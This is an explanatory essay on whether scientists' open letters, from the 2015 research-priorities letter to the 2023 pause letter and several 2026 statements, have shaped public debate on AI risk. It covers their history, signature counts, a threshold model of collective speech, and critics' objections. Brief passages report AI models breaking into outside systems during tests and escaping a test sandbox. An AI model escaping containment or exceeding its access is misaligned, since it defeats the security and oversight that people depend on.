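# Whether open letters by scientists shape debate on AI risk

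## What an open letter is, and the letters written about AI

An open letter is a text that its authors publish for anyone to read, even if they address it to a single person or body. It carries the names of the people who endorse it, called signatories. Scientists have long used open letters to warn about dangers in their own fields, and since 2015 they have used them repeatedly to address artificial intelligence (AI). Several of the AI letters concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others concern weapons that pick their own targets, or how companies test new systems. Researchers, campaigners and journalists disagree about whether the letters have shaped the public debate on AI risk.

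### The parts of a letter

The best-known AI letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023; "the pause letter"), shows how the form works. The signatories claim that AI companies are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can understand or reliably control. They demand a pause of at least six months in training any model more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released a week earlier. They address this demand to "all AI labs", and add that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs do not quickly agree to pause.

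An open letter has an organiser, who settles the wording, collects names, runs the website and talks to the press. For many of the AI letters, that organiser is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit founded in 2014 by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and three others to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Organisers also publish their own material about a letter, which the signatories have not endorsed. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would leave existing products and most AI research alone, and warned that the answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. Such material can go further than the letter. When founders of robotics and AI companies wrote to the United Nations about autonomous weapons in 2017, Fortune (2017) noted that their letter was cautious, but the organisers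 wrote in the press release that the group wanted an international ban.

The first signatories of an open letter usually come together in private. FLI's first AI letter, in January 2015, grew out of a closed conference of AI researchers and specialists from other fields, according to CRASSH, a humanities research centre at the University of Cambridge. David Lie, a Toronto professor who helped draft a letter in October 2026, similarly told Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, that the drafters first talked with people in both AI and computer security. Reporters then build their stories around early signatories, who are not always scientists. The headline of Kahn (2023), *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, put two businessmen ahead of every AI researcher who signed the pause letter.

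Many organisers then open the list to the public. The Future of Life Institute (2016) said that every signature it publishes this way goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and staff review. It marks a signature as "verified" only after contacting the person or finding a public declaration. On the website of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a November 2026 text about the AI company Anthropic, visitors must enter a name and an email address but can leave job title and affiliation blank. Checks like these can establish that a real person signed, but not that the person knows anything about AI.

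### Two precedents

On 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read the Russell–Einstein Manifesto to reporters in London. Eleven people had signed it, including Russell and Albert Einstein, who added his name days before he died that April. The manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It asked governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and it asked scientists to meet and assess the danger. In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, with funding from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. The Pugwash conferences became a regular unofficial channel between Soviet and Western scientists, and historians give them some credit for laying the groundwork for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. In 1995 the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat,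 one of the manifesto's signatories. Governments were slower to respond, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s.

The biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues had a much smaller aim when they published a letter in *Science* in July 1974 about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining DNA from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to voluntarily hold off on two types of experiment: those that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and those that would link DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA able to copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to appoint an advisory committee and write guidelines, and they proposed an international meeting. Researchers largely observed the halt. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced it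 with safety rules graded by risk, and the NIH issued guidelines in 1976. Berg's group got nearly everything it asked for within two years, but it had advantages few later letter-writers could match. Several signatories were doing this kind of research themselves, the halt covered a short list of experiments, and the NIH paid for much of the work.

### The letters about AI

Organisers of AI letters know this history. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its 2017 conference on AI at Asilomar. Its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) likened the signatories to the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Most AI letters are one of five kinds: a research agenda, a ban, a moratorium, a one-sentence statement or an accusation against a company.

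The January 2015 letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), set out a mild research agenda. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it on 11 January. The signatories recommended more research on keeping increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", and attached a document of topics ranging from law and economics to computer security. The letter mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction. Hardly anyone in the field had reason to refuse to sign, and the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computing.

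Bans came next. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack, and in July 2015 AI and robotics researchers called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". According to GBH (2015), this 2015 weapons letter was the idea of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The founders who wrote in August 2017 addressed the states that belong to a UN convention on conventional weapons. By the count of IEEE Spectrum there were 116 founders, from 26 countries. In *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) they implored the diplomats to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers" and left the method open. (The arguments over both letters have a section of their own below.)

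Two texts from autumn 2025 extended the idea of a ban beyond weapons. On 22 September, Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. Its signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that should be off limits everywhere. They gave examples, such as designing biological weapons, but no definitive list. A month later came the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, as well as "strong public buy-in". Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual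 sense," and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The statement does use the word "prohibition", but it includes conditions for lifting it, so it falls somewhere between a ban and a moratorium. The pause letter is a clear example of a moratorium, because its signatories specified the activity to be halted, the threshold and the minimum length of the halt.

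The extinction statement of May 2023, organised by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, is a single sentence that ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested one sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies were among those that the pause letter had asked to stop. The statement gained this broad support, but it doesn't commit its signatories to any particular action.

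CAIS also led the only letter on the list that makes an accusation, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared in November 2026 as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. The signatories write that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", and that it is racing to be the first to build the self-improving AI it warns against. They include people who agree on little else about AI, such as Nate Soares, who heads a research institute devoted to extinction risk, and Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur known for urging faster AI development.

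Three other letters of 2026 do not fit any of the five kinds. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is closer to a political platform. FLI organised it, and some forty organisations endorsed it, including trade unions and religious groups. Its demands range from safety testing to criminal liability for executives. The other two letters ask for new institutions. In September, more than 100 experts called for independent evaluators inside every leading AI company, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (2026). One signatory, the Toronto computer scientist David Duvenaud, said that companies should not be "grading their own homework". In October, scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to Reuters' *Around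 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

| Date | Letter | Organiser | Demand | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research priorities letter | FLI | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | 11,251 on the counter of the Future of Life Institute |
| July 2015 | 2015 weapons letter | Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, with FLI | Ban on offensive autonomous weapons | 34,378 on the counter of the Future of Life Institute |
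| August 2017 | Founders' letter to the UN | Toby Walsh, with FLI | Protection from autonomous weapons | 116 at launch; 110 on the counter of the Future of Life Institute |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | FLI | Halt of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810 on the counter of the Future of Life Institute |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | CAIS | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds at launch, more than 100 of them professors of AI |
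| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI | International agreement on prohibited uses and behaviours by the end of 2026 | More than 200 at launch |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | FLI | Prohibition on superintelligence until two conditions hold | 134,015 in the later list of the Future of Life Institute |
| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | FLI | Human control of AI, safety testing, liability for executives | More than 1 million by September 2026 |
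| September 2026 | Letter on independent evaluators | AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of testing groups | Independent evaluators inside every leading AI company | More than 100 |
| October 2026 | Letter on containment | Scientists in AI and computer security | International body for containment standards and incident reports | About 400 |
| November 2026 | The MisAnthropic Statement | CAIS | Rejection of Anthropic's claim to be a safe company | More than 1,000 by 24 November, by CAIS's count |

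These totals depend heavily on the date. The superintelligence statement had just over 800 names on its first day, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The statement's website later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and FLI's list now shows nearly twice that total. Between those counts, the Center for AI Safety gave a figure of "over 50,000" in its newsletter, which is sometimes wrongly attributed to the pause letter. The pause letter started with about 1,100 names and now has a little under 32,000.

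The totals also include many people who are not AI or robotics researchers. The day after the 2015 weapons letter came out, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people had signed. A later tally from Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign against such weapons, listed 2,981 researchers among 20,171 signatories, about one in seven. The present total of 34,378 is probably far higher than the number of experts who signed in favour of a ban.

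Even a list of experts alone would leave out those who saw the letter and declined to sign, so treating the signatories as typical of their profession is selection bias. LeCun, for example, signed in January 2015 but not in October 2026. Reuters noted that he was then arguing that the recent security incidents came mostly from poor engineering and were no sign of existential risk. A reader who saw only the October list would find his two fellow prizewinners on it but would not learn that he disagreed.

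The table lists only some of the letters. In July 2026 alone, more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned that AI could reshape the global economy (Sunil, 2026, *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*). The same week, an assembly of laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican urged governments to halt the arms races in AI and in nuclear weapons (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*). With so many appeals in circulation, it is hard to attribute any later change to one of them.

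### What "shaping debate" could mean

A letter could affect debate in at least four ways, and each needs its own evidence. One is by drawing attention, which means more news coverage, more conversation, and a rise in salience, or how high people rank an issue among the problems they think important. Another is by changing opinion, which attention alone may not do, since someone can hear about AI every day and keep the same view. To show that a letter changed opinion, a researcher would need answers to the same question from before and after it, or an experiment in which only some people read it. In a US poll that FLI published with the superintelligence statement, 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That poll cannot show an effect of the statement, because the two came out at the same time.

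Letters can also change who gets heard. The organisers of the superintelligence statement wrote that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush. A belief is common knowledge when each person holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. A researcher who privately worries about extinction may speak more freely after seeing a few hundred colleagues express the same worry under their own names. But people whose concerns the organisers left out could get less attention, because reporters have limited space and can call the famous signatories instead.

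Effects on decisions, meaning laws, treaties and what companies build, are the hardest to establish. Elon Musk signed the pause letter while predicting that the leading developers would ignore it, so at least one signatory saw some value in it apart from its demand. Even when a decision matches a letter's demand, the letter may not be the cause, because letters tend to appear when an issue is already gaining attention. By the time scientists asked for an international body in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during tests. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had also already suggested an international board with similar duties, as Riehl pointed out. If governments create such a body, the letter, the incidents and Solomon's suggestion may all have contributed.

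Supporters of open letters say they open up debate by letting scientists discuss in public dangers that few would raise alone. Critics say the letters distort debate or close it off, because famous names and distant scenarios draw attention away from the harm AI systems already do through bias, misinformation, surveillance and job loss. Others say the letters change little, because they make headlines for a few days while governments and companies carry on much as before.

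## The case that open letters start debate

If an open letter is meant to start debate, it can succeed even if nobody does what it asks. Max Tegmark, who helped lead the pause letter, never expected it to produce an immediate pause. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that many people were anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of "being branded Luddite scaremongers". His main goal was to make it safe to ask whether AI development should slow down. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had a similar aim for the extinction statement. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he called for "the conversations that nuclear scientists were having" before anyone had built an atomic bomb.

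Organisers and signatories describe three ways a letter can start a debate. Famous signatories bring a question discussed mainly by specialists into the news. Researchers who worried in private learn that others do too, which makes it less risky for them to speak. Companies or regulators that already want to be careful can cite the letter to justify acting.

### Famous names make news

A letter gives reporters well-known people to quote and an occasion to write about AI risk. The New York Times, the BBC, the Washington Post, Time and four US television networks were among the outlets that covered the pause letter, according to *FLI open letter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worry about AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, signed the letter and promoted it on Twitter. He writes in *The Open Letter Controversy* that his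 tweet became his most viewed ever, with over five million views.

Organisers also pick signatories for the audiences they can reach. Signatories of the superintelligence statement include the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, described this as an attempt to appeal to President Trump's movement. The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed the extinction statement. When Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, asked whether the statement might draw attention away from climate change, McKibben answered that he had "watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years ago" and hoped the world might deal with this problem in time. Someone who follows McKibben for his climate work would probably never read a paper on machine learning.

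The pause letter's news coverage is well documented, but its organisers claim a larger effect. Six months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credited it with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". The institute then listed what had happened since: a stricter draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing widespread concern. An outside assessment, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), concluded that the organisers had failed to win a pause but that the letter "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". Both assessments rely on the order of events. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months before the letter, so millions of people already had their own reasons to talk about AI. Polls and search data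 offer a better test of the letter's effect.

### Private worries and public names

Alongside its extinction statement, *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It intended the statement to "open up discussion" and create common knowledge of how many experts share those concerns. Hendrycks told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He said that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers" among them.

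*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, explains why it matters what people know about each other. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will, the point at which the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers with tenure, because they risk more if only a few people walk out. An AI researcher who works for a company, or who needs a senior colleague's recommendation, may be in a similar position.

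Suppose ten researchers all worry privately about extinction from AI. Three of them will speak in public if at least two others do. The other seven have thresholds of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Nobody is willing to go first, so all ten stay silent, and an outsider might conclude that the field isn't worried.

Now suppose an organiser approaches the three researchers with thresholds of two and tells each of them that the other two will sign. That meets their thresholds, so all three agree. Once the letter comes out with three names, the researcher with a threshold of three speaks as well. That makes four speakers, which is enough for the researcher with a threshold of four, and the process continues until all ten have spoken, without anyone having changed their mind about AI.

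If a single number changes, so that the researcher who needed four others now needs five, the letter comes out with three names and a fourth researcher joins, but no one else does, because everyone still silent needs at least five others. The organiser could avoid this by launching with six names: the four who are already willing and the two who each need five others.

| Thresholds of the ten researchers | Speakers without a letter | Speakers after a letter with three names | Speakers after a letter with six names |
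|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Granovetter wrote the general rule as r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by time t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less. The process stops when F(r) = r. In the second row of the table, exactly four researchers have thresholds of four or less, so the process stops once four have spoken.

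Granovetter's example was a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot. Granovetter concluded that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". For open letters, that means silence before a letter is weak evidence that researchers are unconcerned, and a wave of public statements after it is weak evidence that the letter persuaded anyone.

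CAIS gathered signatures roughly as in the model. Roose reported that the statement went first to a few high-profile experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, and then reached several major AI companies, where some employees signed.

The only evidence that the letters set off such a process is testimony. Tegmark and Hendrycks were describing what other people thought or said in private, which is hard to check. "Coming-out" also seems too strong a term for the most famous signatories. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told a Senate subcommittee earlier that month that the risks were serious enough to warrant government intervention. Hinton said he had left Google to speak more freely, which suggests that speaking out had drawbacks for him. But he left before the statement came out, so the published list of names cannot have reduced those drawbacks. Any such effect would be easier to find among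 less famous people, such as the company employees who signed later.

### Cover for companies and regulators

An executive who slows down alone may lose customers and staff to a rival, and a regulator who acts alone may look alarmist. Both can cite an open letter as support. The Future of Life Institute, answering questions about the pause letter, wrote that it believed the leading AI companies would like a pause but "might feel competitive pressure" to keep training larger models. A public commitment by all of them to pause would relieve that pressure.

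The threshold model also shows why this is difficult. If each of three companies would pause only if the other two did, a letter has to persuade all three at once. In 2023 FLI had hoped to give companies cover to pause, but none of the major ones did. By October 2025 Tegmark no longer expected their help. He told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major US developers about the superintelligence statement but did not expect them to sign, because they were "stuck in this race to the bottom". He wanted instead "to stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in, so his main hope was now to give politicians cover to stop the companies.

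Supporters say the pause letter helped politicians. Tegmark told Albergotti that all sorts of them suddenly felt "so comfortable asking questions about this". Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford who signed the letter, told Analytics India Magazine that the Overton window, the range of ideas people can discuss in politics without seeming extreme, "does seem to have shifted". Holly Elmore, who organises the campaign group PauseAI US, writes in *Overton window shift amnesia* that when she started, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her a pause was "all but impossible", technically and politically. She had asked them because the idea had polled well after FLI's letter. About three years later, she saw the idea moving quickly into the mainstream.

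All three of these people wanted the letter to work, and they were judging the motives of others. A statement from a minister or an executive that the letter had made it easier to act would be better evidence. FLI did point to one public act, writing that the UN agency UNESCO had used the letter within days to urge member states to move faster on AI ethics principles. But UNESCO already had those principles, so at most the letter helped it press for something it already wanted.

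### Why a short text gathers more names

Each claim in a letter gives people another reason not to sign it. If each claim independently puts off one in ten people who would otherwise sign, a letter with one claim keeps 90% of its potential signatories and a letter with ten keeps about 35%. Hendrycks gave Meyer a similar reason for limiting the extinction statement to 22 words, saying that with a longer text "people might object to small details". He told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to push for "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions".

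This approach brought in people who had objected to the pause letter. Altman had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but he signed the sentence, which did not call for a pause. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had responded to the pause letter with *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, a post whose title asked for "a coherent reason", signed it too. So did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called for shutting down AI scaling entirely. He told Sullivan, in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, that the sentence sounds true whether you think the problem is more or less under control or expect AI to kill everyone by default, and he called that "a tent large enough to include me".

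Readers learn little about what each signatory believes from a sentence that suits such different people. As the Columbia Journalism Review pointed out, the signatories do not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Readers can see that Altman and Yudkowsky both take extinction from AI seriously, but not how likely either of them thinks it is. The sentence also contains no policy proposal. Meyer suspected that this was a big part of its appeal to executives, since it left their companies' options open. Hendrycks said he hoped the sentence would inspire "additional thought on policies" that could reduce the risks.

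The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported the same argument over the superintelligence statement. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that the statement did not explain how to carry out a prohibition, which would be hard to do. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that statements of consensus motivate people to work out the details. That is a fair defence of a text meant to start a debate, but it depends on somebody working out those details afterwards.

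A more specific demand can also leave details unsettled. On the day the pause letter came out, Marcus asked how anyone could tell which systems were "more powerful than GPT-4" when OpenAI had not published that model's architecture or training data. FLI later suggested measuring this by the amount of computation in a training run.

### Signatories who disagree with the text

FLI's staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. Some of them disagreed with parts of it, and critics could reasonably question the value of their signatures.

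Marcus is the best-known example. The letter warns of AI that might outsmart and replace people, but he thought language models were "shallow, and not close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks). He worried more about misinformation, and feared that digital manipulation would make the 2024 election a "train wreck", according to Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the "information apocalypse" looms, expert says* (2023). VentureBeat reported him saying that he "didn't let perfect be the enemy of the good". He agreed with the letter in spirit, and said he had promoted it to start "the conversation we desperately need to have".

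In his longer defence, Marcus granted that the letter contained hype. But he argued that most of its critics had offered no alternative, and that doing nothing was the most foolish option. He wrote that many signatories were at least as worried about short-term risks as about long-term ones. He thought the real news was that unlikely allies had come together, including himself and Bengio, whom he had debated heatedly in 2019.

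Signing the letter for its spirit, as Marcus did, is reasonable if the letter's purpose is to start a conversation. When a sceptic and a believer both ask for caution, the case for caution does not depend on a single theory of what AI will become. His reason is weaker if organisers use the number of names to measure support for a six-month halt. It is also hard to reconcile with his wish that people judge the letter by what it said. Marcus has explained his reasons publicly, and Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed other early signatories about theirs.

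False signatures were a separate problem. FLI admitted that the text had spread on social media before its planned release, and that some people had maliciously added other people's names. False names undermine common knowledge, because a worried researcher takes courage from a list only if the names on it are real. FLI said that it then improved its process and that all the names at the top of the list were genuine. Two months later, CAIS confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact.

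### When celebrities lead the story

If famous signatories bring a letter into the news, the coverage may also focus on them. The headline of O'Brien's article on the superintelligence statement began with Prince Harry and Meghan Markle and did not mention Hinton or Bengio, who know far more about AI.

The organisers see that as a sign of progress. Tegmark told O'Brien that "in the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds", but that the criticism had now "gone very mainstream". CAIS argued in its newsletter that critics used to dismiss the idea of superintelligence because it lacked mainstream scientific and public support, and that the range of signatories showed opinions were changing. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, said in the press release by Hardin that nobody developing these systems had been asking humanity "if this is OK".

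These are good reasons to let people without technical training take part in the debate. But a prince's signature is not evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous, and FLI approached many of these people, so the list partly reflects its skill at recruiting. The harm to the scientists' message was limited in this case, since O'Brien printed the statement in full and quoted Russell's defence of it, and the headline mentioned the proposed ban.

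## The case that open letters distort or close debate

Three days after the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, four researchers whose work it cited responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real, but thought these were overshadowed by "fearmongering and AI hype". They were dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed, and they thought the letter had started the wrong conversation.

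Critics have accused the people behind AI letters of putting imagined dangers ahead of real ones, deciding who counts as an expert, serving the companies that build AI, and splitting researchers into two camps. These charges often appear together in one article, but they depend on different evidence, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

### Imagined dangers ahead of present harms

Gebru and her co-authors said the pause letter ignored three kinds of present harm: companies exploit workers and take data on a huge scale to make products that enrich a few firms, synthetic media spreads prejudice and makes information less reliable, and power is becoming concentrated in a few hands. They also objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds", arguing that people who believe a chatbot has a mind trust its output too readily and blame it for harm that its makers are responsible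 for.

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan went through the letter question by question in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were the right subjects, but thought the signatories had focused on the wrong version of each problem.

| Subject | Danger in the pause letter | Harm that Kapoor and Narayanan considered real |
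|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Machines flood the media with propaganda | People rely on chatbots for facts, though the models only produce plausible text |
| Work | AI automates all jobs | Companies use artists' work without paying and gain power over workers |
| Safety | Nonhuman minds take control of civilisation | Attackers hijack AI assistants to steal data or shut down systems |

Kapoor and Narayanan gave examples of harm that AI was already causing. The news site CNET used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. Workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT earned less than two dollars an hour. A halt on new models would not have helped CNET's readers or those workers, because the tools were already in use. Kapoor and Narayanan also accused the signatories of "criti-hype", criticism that takes a company's boasts about its product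 at face value. The signatories had relied on OpenAI's own paper for the claim that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks.

Many researchers made the same argument that year. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, told readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* listed harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said the focus on hypothetical risks drew attention away from regulation and enforcement that people needed immediately.

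Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) challenged the signatories of the extinction statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or the next ones might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories thought the danger was some way off and depended on an unforeseeable scientific advance, more urgent harms should come first. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it. They also thought that a person using AI recklessly or maliciously could do the same damage long before any AI did it alone.

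The dilemma leaves out dangers that are distant but slow to prepare for. If a system is fifteen years away and working out how to control it takes ten, the work has to start within five. Bengio gave a similar reason for signing the pause letter. He wrote that laws and regulators take time, so it was important to raise awareness quickly and encourage "a greater public debate".

Some signatories also rejected the critics' account of their fears. In Friends of Europe's *The world needs a time out on AI development*, a group who had signed the pause letter wrote that they did not expect language models to become sentient and turn on humanity. They feared that malign actors would use the models to manipulate societies. So Gebru and her co-authors went too far in writing that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. They listed three such harms, and the watermarking they agreed with is a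 remedy for one of them. Their complaint holds up better as one about proportion, since a reader who remembers only one line of the letter will probably remember the one about minds that might replace us.

The boundary between speculative and real risks has also moved since 2023. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026), after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing. Kapoor and Narayanan had classed loss of control as science fiction and security as a real harm. A sandbox escape belongs in both categories because the model itself breaches security. But such an escape is far less serious than extinction, and it is no reason to delay addressing present harms, such as artists going unpaid.

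### Who counts as an expert

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), one of the editorial's two main complaints was that the doomsday narrative lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI's risks and shuts out other people.

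One complaint about letters signed mainly by people who build AI is that training a neural network teaches someone what the network can do, but very little about how a housing office uses a score or what months of filtering violent text do to a person. Gebru and her co-authors wanted a say for immigrants who face "digital border walls", artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. They did not want to leave the decisions to academics either, because they considered most academics in the field financially beholden to Silicon Valley. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records a harsher version of the complaint, that elites worry about extinction because it is the one AI disaster likely to affect them.

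Huw Price and Matthew Connelly answered the editorial within weeks. Both have held senior posts at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, so they were defending their own field. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) proposed that people facing a new danger should listen to the experts, expect them to say unwelcome things, and ignore attacks on their motives unless those bear on whether the advice is credible. Their example was the space shuttle Challenger, which launched in January 1986. The night before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals, warned that the cold made it too dangerous to fly. Thiokol's managers first backed them and recommended a delay, but gave way when NASA officials objected, and seven people died. Price and Connelly thought *Nature* was dismissing leading scientists in the same way, without comparable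 expertise on its side.

The comparison has a weakness that they partly admit. Thiokol's engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody had built the kind of AI that the letters warned of. "Listen to the experts" is also poor guidance when experts disagree. Margaret Mitchell, who used to oversee ethical AI research at Google, was one of the four who answered the pause letter. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun assess the danger so differently that, as Swoboda and colleagues observe, at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

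Organisers have since partly addressed this complaint by recruiting more widely, notably for the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but they still choose whom to approach first and what the text says.

### Who gains from the warning

Warnings about AI's dangers can also promote the companies that build it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology and the press, argued in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* that Sam Altman's frequent descriptions of OpenAI's work as frightening were part of its marketing. A machine that might become superintelligent attracts investors and engineers for the same reason that it alarms everyone else. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* carried the criticism that the extinction statement was "self-serving hype".

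Weiss-Blatt made a separate accusation against campaigners who sell no AI, writing that panic is their product and their source of income. She pointed out that Elon Musk's foundation had supplied 3.5 million of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 4 million euros in funding for 2021. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell likewise complained that the pause letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI". Musk had launched an AI business by that July, according to the BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*. A pause only on systems above the level of GPT-4 would have given a newcomer time to catch up.

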